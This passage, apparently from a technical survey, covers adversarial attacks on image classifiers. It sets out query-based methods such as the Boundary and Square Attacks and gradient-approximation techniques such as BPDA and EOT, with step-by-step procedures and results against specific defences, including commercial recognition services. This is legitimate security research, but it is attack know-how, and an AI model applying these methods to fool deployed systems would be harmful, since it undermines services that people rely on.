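The 100-pixel model shows why the boundary is a useful place to search. At the original score of 0.5, moving one pixel by 0.1 never changes the label. But if the attacker finds an image that scores 0.005, the same move changes the score to either −0.005 or 0.015. These scores have different labels, so the attacker can tell the sign of that pixel's weight from the label, and can learn all the signs from 100 labels.

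Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack's changes to images were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, another gradient method. But the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes.

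Most of the 1.2 million queries go into the final refinements. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues began with a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat in the picture, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

Defensive distillation gave almost no protection. On MNIST, the median squared change needed to fool the network rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ without distillation to 4.2 × 10⁻³ with it. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of about half in Euclidean distance. Carlini and Wagner had already found with a gradient attack that distillation added little protection, and that it increased the distance more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

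Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial image-recognition services from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name that each service returned. They published five adversarial images for each service but no success rate. A few of the changes were as small as those on ImageNet, but most were far larger, and some left slightly visible noise.

### Random search with squares

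Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made querying much cheaper for attackers who can see scores. Their attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. For a maximum-change budget, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering a colour channel by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and choose at random whether each colour channel inside it goes up or down by ε.
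3. Keep the change if it reduces the margin of the correct class over its strongest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label is wrong.

Every step moves the image by a large amount, so a loss surface that is flat or jagged at small scales makes little difference.

In the 100-pixel model, choosing every pixel's change by coin toss had less than one chance in a million of flipping the label. Suppose the attacker instead starts with those random changes, reverses them one pixel at a time and keeps each reversal that lowers the score. About half the pixels start with the wrong sign, and correcting one lowers the score by 0.02. From a typical start, 26 corrections flip the label, and the attacker finds them in about 50 queries.

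On ordinary ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05, the Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries for ResNet-50 and succeeded on every image. For Inception v3, it needed an average of 197 and failed on 0.3% of images. For VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes the attack starts with were enough to fool the network on at least half the images.

Changing pixels in squares accounts for much of the reduction in queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs, the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. They explain that convolutional networks apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a square covers more complete patches than any other shape of the same area. An attacker who knows roughly how such networks work can therefore ignore most of the possible changes, which makes the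 search easier than the number of pixels suggests.

The Square Attack was also tested on networks with masked gradients. Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing are defences that constrain a network's logits during training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, one run of projected gradient descent reduced their accuracy to 62.4% and 70.6%. One run of the Square Attack, limited to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 6.1% and 2.6%. Projected gradient descent needed 10,000 restarts to reach similar accuracies of 4.1% and 5.0%.

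Another case is the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against maximum-change attacks. Under a Euclidean budget of 2.5, its accuracy was 36.0% against projected gradient descent with 100 restarts and 2.4% against the Square Attack. Two other query attacks were much weaker than projected gradient descent, leaving accuracy at 75.8% and 94.9%. Avoiding the gradient is therefore not enough to get past masking unless the search method also suits the problem.

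### Limiting queries and distorting scores

These results refute the premise that practical attackers must differentiate the target's loss. Defenders can still argue that the search takes too many queries, but whether that makes an attack impractical depends on whether the attacker has a copy of the model. A white-box attacker has one and can run the Square Attack on it privately, limited only by computing time. Wang and colleagues promised security against an attacker who knows everything, so a limit on queries cannot support their claim.

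A company that keeps its model on its own servers is in a better position because it can withhold scores, which pushes attackers towards methods that need more queries, such as the Boundary Attack, and it can limit how many queries each customer makes. Papernot and colleagues noted that attackers could get round a quota by spreading their queries over several accounts. They also reduced the queries needed for a ten-round substitute from 102,400 to 3,600, with a modest loss of fidelity, by adding new images for only a random sample of the set after the first few rounds. A limit of a few hundred queries per image doesn't stop an attacker who uses a substitute, because the attacker trains it once and can then make any number of adversarial images without further queries.

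Some defenders return scores but add random noise to them or to the image. An attacker can average several answers to reduce the noise, although this takes more queries.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed to mislead the attacker systematically. Their defence leaves the model unchanged but alters the probabilities that it returns. Let f be the gap between the two highest true probabilities, which the attacker wants to reduce, and f̃ the same gap in the altered ones. The defence looks for altered probabilities that

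minimise ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩

where the brackets multiply the two gradients pixel by pixel and add up the results. A low value means that the gradient the attacker can infer points away from the true one. The top label must stay the same, and the changes to the probabilities may add up to at most 0.5 before a final rescaling. An exact solution is impractical, so the defence uses an approximation based on the derivatives of the logits. It adds about 15% to the time needed to classify an image.

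Javeri and colleagues allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which each attack succeeded. Random logit scaling multiplies the logits by a random factor, and Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) reshapes the scores so that they often rise when they should fall.

| Attack | No defence | Random scaling | AAA | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
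| Square Attack, maximum change | 99.38 | 47.31 | 43.41 | 30.71 |
| Square Attack, Euclidean | 87.76 | 12.76 | 9.77 | 4.15 |
| SignHunter, maximum change | 98.97 | 21.06 | 32.09 | 14.53 |
| Bandits, maximum change | 98.03 | 25.11 | 38.08 | 28.12 |
| BruSLeAttack, few pixels | 79.78 | 51.77 | 66.78 | 38.59 |

On ImageNet, the defence reduced the Square Attack's success rate against a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, from 97.90% to 33.83%. AAA reduced it further, to 26.74%. Accuracy on unaltered images never fell, because the top label never changes.

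However, the returned probabilities become much less reliable. On ImageNet, the changes to them totalled 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA. This would be a disadvantage for a customer who needs to know how confident the model is.

One of the paper's theorems predicts slower attacks when the angle between the two gradients exceeds 90°, but the average angles in the ten ImageNet examples were between 24.5° and 84.4°, many of them near 50°. At 50°, the false gradient still points partly in the right direction. Another theorem implies that, at this angle, a random search with very small steps would misjudge at least 50/180, or about 28%, of its steps, which slows the search but doesn't stop it.

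Javeri and colleagues tested Gradient Confusion on the vision transformer with two adaptive attacks built on the Square Attack. One averages ten outputs for the same query and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other, the Pendulum attack, reverses direction when progress stalls and succeeded on 30.12%. The better of the two attacks succeeded more often against two other defences, reaching 36.19% against random scaling and 40.53% against AAA.

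These tests are weak evidence that Gradient Confusion withstands an attacker who knows how it works. The defence involves no randomness, so an attack that repeats a query ten times and averages the identical answers wastes nine queries. If the adaptive attacks used the maximum-change budget, both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.83% of images. In a more demanding test, the attacker would try to reconstruct the true probabilities from the altered ones, or would have far more than 1,000 queries.

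The defence also leaves every label unchanged, so the Boundary Attack and a substitute trained on labels would work exactly as they do on the undefended model. Even the Square Attack's remaining successes on CIFAR-10 seem to depend little on the scores. Under the maximum-change budget, they took 11 queries on average, which suggests that the opening stripes or the first few squares were often enough to fool the model.

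### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

Attackers who can see undistorted scores need few queries. Javeri and colleagues tested the Square Attack on networks with no defence, limiting each attack to 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.38% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of 112 queries, and on 99.47% of ImageNet images for ResNet-50 with an average of 134. The averages count only successful attacks.

Attacks that use only labels still need more queries, but they have improved considerably since the Boundary Attack. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) attributes the early methods' heavy use of queries to random sampling, which ignored the results of earlier queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, showed that a family of label-only attacks that flip the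 signs of pixel changes in effect approximates the sign of the true gradient. They choose a starting direction closer to that sign than a random one, without using any queries. Their attack outperformed earlier label-only methods, especially when queries were scarce, and they tested it on commercial services and adversarially trained networks.

Attackers also combine querying with transfer. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that searching by queries alone can be inefficient for large images, and describes attacks that first learn from a substitute model which changes are likely to work. One of them, CGAttack, keeps part of what it learned from the substitute and adjusts the rest by querying the target.

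## Attacks that substitute an approximate gradient

Query and transfer attacks do not use the target's gradient, but a white-box attacker can also replace the missing gradient with an approximation. The case for blocking the gradient assumes that a defence can prevent this even when its design is public. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested that assumption on defences newly accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They described three ways a defence can make its own gradient unusable and how to get around each.

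### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect. Rounding causes this, and numerical instability can cause it by accident, as can a differentiable operation whose gradient doesn't lead towards a higher loss.

A stochastic gradient arises when a defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image. The attacker computes a gradient for one set of random choices, but that gradient may be wrong for the next set.

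A vanishing or exploding gradient often comes from a defence that runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies one factor for every pass. If each factor is 0.1, fifty passes give 10⁻⁵⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, and if each is 10, they give 10⁵⁰, which is too large to store.

Attackers use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for shattered gradients, Expectation over Transformation (EOT) for stochastic ones, and reparameterisation for vanishing or exploding ones. They often combine these techniques or use one in place of another.

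### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

When a preprocessor g comes before the classifier f, the attacker lacks only a useful value for the factor ∂g/∂x. BPDA fills the gap with the derivative of a smooth stand-in s, whose outputs are close to those of g:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂g · ∂g/∂x ≈ ∂L/∂g · ∂s/∂x

Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Run the current image through the real preprocessor and the classifier, and compute the loss.
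2. Backpropagate from the loss to the preprocessor's output.
3. Multiply by the derivative of s to carry the gradient back to the image.
4. Move the image along this gradient and project it back into the budget.

Many preprocessors only clean an image slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, can then serve as the stand-in. Its derivative is 1, which gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

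The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. People who train networks had long used the same trick, called the straight-through estimator, to pass gradients through threshold functions. Lecture notes from the University of Washington trace it to a 2013 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who credited earlier lecture notes by Hinton.

In the 100-pixel model with pixels rounded to multiples of 0.05, the score is w · g(x), where g is the rounding. If the attacker treats rounding as the identity when passing the gradient back, the result is w, the model's weights, instead of zero. The attacker then moves every pixel by 0.02 per step in the direction that should lower the score. After one step, all the pixels round back to their old values and the score stays at 0.5. But the attacker keeps the unrounded image, so the changes add up. The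 score falls to 0 after two steps and to −0.5 after four, when each pixel has changed by 0.08.

The attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. With a budget of 0.06 per pixel, an attacker who ignored the rounding would calculate a score of −0.1 and believe the attack had worked. The real model rounds each change down to 0.05 and returns a score of 0, so the label does not flip. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions was many times less effective against one of the ICLR defences and completely ineffective against another.

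BPDA also exposes a tension in the three requirements that Wang and colleagues set in 2016. If a preprocessor keeps the information the classifier needs by returning nearly the same picture, the identity function approximates it well.

### Expectation over Transformation

Now suppose the defender draws a random transformation t from a distribution T and classifies t(x). A white-box attacker knows T but not the draw. EOT, which Athalye and three other researchers had introduced in 2017, attacks the average over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k samples:

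∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The attacker draws k transformations, backpropagates through each, averages the gradients, takes a step, and draws new transformations for the next step. If the transformations are also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate the derivative for each draw.

For example, suppose the defender of the unrounded 100-pixel model sets a random half of the pixels to zero, doubles the rest, and averages the scores over many draws. The average score is still about 0.5. A gradient from one draw is zero for about 50 pixels, so a full step of 0.1 in the others only lowers the average score to about 0. With ten draws, the chance that a given pixel is set to zero in all of them is about one in a thousand, so the attacker almost always gets every sign right, and a step of 0.1 in every pixel lowers the average score to about −0.5.

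### Reparameterisation

Some defences replace the image through a long search, such as looking for the most similar image of an approved kind. Backpropagating through every step of the search makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid the search by finding a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then looks for a z such that h(z) is close to the original image and the classifier mislabels h(z). The attacker computes the gradient through f(h(z)), which doesn't include the loop.

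A defence might slowly convert each colour picture to the nearest grey one. An attacker could let z be a grey picture and let h copy it into the three colour channels. The defence leaves h(z) unchanged, so the attacker can treat the classifier as undefended, but has to find an adversarial example among grey pictures.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues studied nine papers that reported robustness to white-box attacks. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs of robustness and one whose inventors claimed robustness only to black-box attacks. They first reproduced each paper's results using that paper's attacks, then ran their own attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

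The table shows accuracies in percent. Budgets are maximum changes per pixel unless marked as Euclidean, and 0.031 is about eight brightness levels.

| Defence | Gradient | Dataset | Budget | Claimed | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50 | 0 |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | Euclidean, 1% of the image's length | over 60 | 0 |
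| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | – | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | – | 0.1 (corrected) |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | Euclidean, about 4 | 70 or more | 55 |
| Adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | upheld | 47 |
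| Cascade adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16 | 15 |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues counted six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. PixelDefend counts as completely broken because its 9% accuracy is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

The two remaining defences are forms of adversarial training and leave the gradient usable. Cascade adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from an earlier model. The robustness claimed for it was much weaker than that of the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept over 70% accuracy at the same budget of 0.015.

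### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Its four inventors, including Goodfellow, wanted a very non-linear input to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow blamed for adversarial examples. They were not trying to hide the gradient.

*Thermometer Encoding*, a 2017 workshop version of the work, acknowledges that nobody can backpropagate through the encoding, so it introduces its own white-box attacks. The stronger one treats each pixel's code as a blend of all the possible codes, follows the gradient over these blends, and converts the final blend into the nearest real code. The paper reports that training the network on examples made with this attack raised accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 to 79.16%, from a previous best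 of 50.00%.

Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding on the backward pass. For a pixel x and level k out of l, their stand-in is

s(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

Rounding the stand-in up to a whole number gives the real code. (The paper prints "floor", which would make every entry zero for any pixel below 1.) The stand-in has slope 1 at every level that the pixel exceeds and slope 0 at the others. For a pixel of 0.66, the approximate derivative of the loss is therefore the sum of its derivatives with respect to the first six entries.

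Without adversarial training, the attack used by the defence's inventors left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA left 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to the weak attack used in training, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

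### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. The first enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 by 330, and the second places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. The two steps allow 12,528 patterns and need no retraining. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition.

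They tested attackers who ignored the defence, attackers who assumed one fixed pattern, and attackers who tried to fool 21 fixed patterns at once. The table gives the defended Inception v3 network's accuracy on images that the network classified correctly before they added the random steps.

| Attack | Ignores the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step, ε = 10/255 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
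| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attack would consider all the patterns, but called this "computationally impossible" because it would take an extremely long time and "may not even converge". Their own results gave reason to doubt this, since all three attacks did much better with 21 patterns than with one.

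An attacker doesn't have to consider every pattern, because the error in an average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, regardless of how many patterns exist. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people are surveyed and hardly at all on the country's population.

The 21 patterns were a problem because they never changed. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns but only to 62.9% on freshly drawn ones, so it had fitted its changes to the fixed patterns. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which draws from the whole distribution. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and every targeted attack produced its chosen label. They counted an attack as successful only if the defended network was wrong ten times out of ten. Their budget was also smaller than the one that had left accuracy at 32.8%.

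### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) observed in *PixelDefend* that adversarial images are improbable as images. Their defence uses PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates the probability of each pixel value given the pixels before it. PixelDefend works through an image in order, replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 brightness levels, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised a classifier's lowest accuracy under attacks of up to eight levels from 0% to 46%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to 85%.

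They gave three reasons for thinking that an attack on the whole system would be difficult:

- They had tried to backpropagate through the entire purification process. The gradient vanished and the attack returned the original images, after about ten hours of computing for 100 images.
- Gradient methods had also failed to find more probable images under PixelCNN, and often found less probable ones.
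- The classifier and PixelCNN were trained separately, so a change that fools one is unlikely to suit the other.

Song and colleagues presented these reasons as evidence rather than proof, and invited others to attack their code. The first two reasons concern the difficulty of differentiating PixelCNN, which BPDA avoids. Athalye and colleagues ran the purification on the forward pass, used an approximate derivative on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9%. This result also counts against the third reason, because it shows that images that survive purification and still fool the classifier are common. Uesato and colleagues had already measured a similar accuracy, about 10%, using a quite different method based on estimated gradients.

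Adding PixelDefend to a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues made it no more robust than the adversarial training alone.

### Five input transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues made the most direct case for obfuscation among the nine papers. They wrote that the strength of their two best defences "lies in their non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness". One drops random pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the remaining ones. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a collection of a million small patches of clean photographs, so the result contains no pixels from the attacked image. They also tested cropping, reducing the number of colours, and JPEG compression.

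Guo and colleagues expected the defence to hold even against an attacker who knew the transformation. But in their "gray-box" tests, the attacker had the network's weights and did not know that a defence existed.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against colour reduction and JPEG compression, and both methods together against pixel dropping and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence. Quilting's clean patches give little protection because the attacker's changes still influence which patches it selects.

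They attacked each transformation separately, and in a conference talk they accepted that a combination might do better. But they replied that combining weak defences rarely makes a strong one unless there is reason to think the defences cover each other's weaknesses. They also noted that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the defender does it, though that would mean keeping part of the defence secret.

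### A mistaken attack on activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, took an idea from game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent is often random. Their defence randomly sets some of a network's intermediate values to zero. In a layer with values hⱼ, it makes r random draws, choosing each value with probability

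pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

The defence keeps value j if at least one draw selects it, which happens with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. It divides each value it keeps by qⱼ so that the layer's average output stays the same.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning by averaging the gradient over ten draws, and reported that its accuracy fell to 0%. Dhillon, who had worked on the defence, and Carlini, who had worked on the attack, corrected this result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The original defence averages its output over many runs of the network. Carlini had left out this averaging when he rebuilt the defence, then doubled r to restore normal accuracy, which made his version weaker than the original.

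The 2018 attack reached its target on fewer than half the images when run against the correct version, even after more than 10,000 steps. Examples made on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the pruning on the forward pass and took the gradient from the unpruned network. This attack, a form of BPDA, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The conclusion about the defence held up, although the attack that first supported it did not. They warned that BPDA applies an incorrect gradient and often weakens an attack unless the attacker uses it very carefully, so it is no "magic black-box".

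### A detector that needed no approximation

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours grow. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th of k neighbours, the estimate is

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k) )⁻¹

Ma and colleagues computed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is estimated from an image's distances to its nearest neighbours, at every layer of a network. They found higher values for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. They argued that a detector built on LID was hard to evade, though they did not propose it as a defence, because an attack that tried to lower LID while fooling the classifier never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attributed this failure to the gradient of LID, which is computed from the image's current neighbours even though those neighbours change as the attack alters the image.

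The attack evaded the detector without using its gradient. It used adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The paper reports an accuracy of 5% at a budget of 0.031 in its summary, but 2% at 0.015 in its detailed account. These figures can't both reflect the best possible attack, because a larger budget would not make that attack less effective.

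Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found separately that LID fails to characterise adversarial examples made on another model.

### Why Defense-GAN fell only partly

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to x and classifies G(z) instead. When Samangouei et al. ran Carlini and Wagner's attack by backpropagating through this search, it fooled the classifier on at most 30% of the images, even with no limit on the size of the change.

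Athalye and colleagues reparameterised the problem by searching over z directly:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer. This found an adversarial digit every time, in under a minute each. The average change was 1.46 times as large as for an undefended classifier. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits alone, since the generator itself produced them, and would therefore misclassify them all.

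The real defence searches imperfectly and moves such digits to slightly different ones, which the classifier often gets right. Against this defence, BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy, even though it was allowed large changes. Athalye and colleagues divide the Euclidean distance by the number of pixels and give a maximum of 0.0051, which is a distance of about 4 for a 784-pixel digit. Fooling the undefended classifier took a distance of 1.45 on average.

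Defense-GAN therefore gave measurable protection on handwritten digits, although part of it came from errors in the search. The experiment doesn't show whether a better attack would overcome the rest.

### When the stand-in is poor

BPDA needs a stand-in that resembles the real function, and later work confirms that the choice of stand-in matters. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One attack used the identity function as the stand-in, and another used a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to copy the defence's output. The two best attacks were the U-Net attack and ordinary projected gradient descent through the real compression model.

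Diffusion purification, a newer relative of PixelDefend, adds noise to an image and then removes it by running a generative model many times. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that exact gradients through this process take too much time and memory, so attackers commonly treat the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. High accuracy under this attack may reflect a poor approximation as much as a robust model.

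A failed BPDA attack is hardest to interpret when the defence doesn't return an image. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies models that classify the parameters of a function fitted to the picture, where the gradient vanishes in the fitting process. Under BPDA with the identity as the approximation to the fitting step, these models stayed much more accurate than ordinary classifiers usually are under attack. But fitted parameters don't resemble pixels, so the identity is a doubtful approximation, and the result is weak evidence about how the models would fare against a better one.

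The 2018 results have held up for defences that the identity function approximates reasonably well. In *DRIFT*, BPDA combined with EOT reduced accuracy to 0% on every network tested with JPEG compression as the defence. Researchers still use BPDA to test new defences, including some designed to resist it. *DIGN* (2026), for example, tests a defence that adds noise and filters the image, and reports 75.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of BPDA that switches off the noise on the forward pass. BPDA as first described runs the complete defence on that pass.

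### The non-invertible transformations of 2016

Athalye and colleagues neither tested nor cited the transformations of Wang and colleagues, so their study provides no direct evidence about those transformations. Neither of the two October designs blocks the gradient, so an attacker doesn't need Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) against them. The attacker can average out the linear mapping's noise with Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

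Locally linear embedding (LLE) is a harder case because it turns an image into a much shorter vector, so the identity function can't approximate it. An attacker would have to train a differentiable network to imitate LLE, then use the real LLE on the forward pass and the network on the backward pass. Even if LLE is hard to invert, that doesn't rule out this attack, because the attack never inverts it.

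Wang and colleagues reported that an attack using a differentiable approximation of LLE failed. This is only weak evidence that the derivative can't be approximated, because attacks on PixelDefend also failed completely when an approximation replaced the defence on both the forward and backward passes. Those attacks succeeded once the attacker used the real defence on the forward pass and the approximation only on the backward pass.

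## Attempts to build stronger gradient blocking

Athalye and colleagues could often treat a preprocessor as the identity function because most preprocessors in 2018 returned an image close to the input. Some researchers concluded that these defences had blocked the gradient too weakly, and that a defence designed to resist Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and Expectation over Transformation (EOT) might still hold. This hope is reasonable because an attack that breaks seven defences will not necessarily break an eighth whose designers have studied the attack.

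### Four properties for a preprocessor

In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues list four properties that a preprocessor g should have when it stands in front of a classifier f:

1. It keeps the classifier's answers on ordinary images, so that f(g(x)) = f(x).
2. Its output differs greatly from its input, so that g(x) is not close to x.
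3. It is random, so that the same image gives a different output each time.
4. It is not differentiable.

Without the first property, the classifier would be useless. The second targets BPDA, which usually replaces g with the identity on the backward pass. Randomness is meant to stop the attacker from finding a better replacement than the identity. Non-differentiability is meant to stop EOT, which averages the gradients of f(g(x)) and therefore, the paper argues, needs those gradients to exist.

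Only the requirement for a large difference was new, and Qiu and colleagues agree that earlier defences lacked this difference. Guo and colleagues' pixel dropping and quilting were already random and non-differentiable, and BPDA combined with EOT still broke both.

A preprocessor g can change an image greatly without changing its label. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left, for example, changes nearly every pixel value, but people see the same scene. An attacker can still differentiate the shift exactly, because each output pixel is a copy of one input pixel. The true derivative of g can therefore be easy to compute even when g(x) differs so much from x that the identity is a poor approximation of g.

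### The two preprocessors and their results

Qiu and colleagues' two preprocessors both start with Feature Distillation, a form of JPEG compression adapted to neural networks. One then applies Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding. The other applies a new operation, Random Distortion over Grids. It divides the image into cells and randomly stretches or compresses each by up to 15%, which drops some pixels and moves the rest.

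On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pictures scored 0.31 after compression and grid distortion, compared with 0.88 after Guo and colleagues' pixel dropping. The classifier still labelled 95% of the test images correctly.

The test used 100 ImageNet photographs that the undefended network classified correctly. The attacker tried to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label, and could change the pixel values by a root mean square of up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The attack using BPDA with EOT produced the chosen label on 7% of images for the grid version and 9% for the resizing version.

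The 7% figure understates the damage. Accuracy on the attacked images fell to 58%, so 42% of them were mislabelled, even though the attack was designed to produce one particular label each time. Qiu and colleagues write that their defence can handle untargeted attacks in the same way, but they did not test any.

They also designed an attack, which they call semi-brute-force. The attacker ignores the compression, uses EOT to generate examples that fool the classifier when only the random distortion is applied, and tests each one on the complete defence until one fools it. The table shows how many rounds this took to reach a given success rate against the grid version with one, two or three layers of compression.

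| Compression layers | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14 | 38 | 59 | 207 | 7,424 |
| Two | 31 | 83 | 538 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Three | 57 | 216 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

Qiu and colleagues reply that the attack takes too much computing time to be practical and that a defender can increase that time by adding layers. Ten thousand rounds took 19 hours and 54 minutes on a server with four graphics cards. But most of that time went on the hardest images. At the same pace, the attack on the single-layer version would reach 50% success in about seven minutes and 70% in about 25 minutes.

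A more damaging result is that the semi-brute-force attack had succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds, while BPDA with EOT had succeeded on fewer than 10%. An attack that ignores part of a defence should not beat a good attack on the whole defence, so the 7% probably reflects a poor attack. Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure of BPDA with EOT to the large difference between g(x) and x, which suggests that the attack substituted the identity for the distortion as well as the compression.

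An attacker could instead differentiate exactly through the distortion and use the real compression on the forward pass, replacing it with a stand-in only on the backward pass. This might be hard, because compression alone kept the success rate of targeted BPDA attacks below 20% for 50 rounds. But once the attack had used its full budget, the accuracy of the model defended by compression alone had fallen to 10%. Qiu and colleagues themselves suggest, as future work, an attack that accounts for the compression.

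### Larger collections and hidden preprocessing

*FenceBox*, by several of the same researchers, extends the approach to 15 preprocessors that distort, compress or add noise to an image. One shifts the image by up to 16% of its side, rotates it by up to four degrees and rescales it by up to 16%, all at random. A user can choose one preprocessor or combine several, which the team says makes attacks significantly harder and more resource-intensive. The team lists projected gradient descent and BPDA as the advanced attacks in its evaluation, but not EOT, the usual attack on random preprocessors.

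*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) hides the preprocessing layer from the attacker. It reported "reasonable" success against the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, but argued that the concept "actually makes their attack void". This holds for BPDA in its usual form, because an attacker who doesn't know the preprocessor can't run it on the forward pass. But the protection lasts only while the design stays secret, and a transfer attack can be run without knowing the design.

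### k-Winners-Take-All

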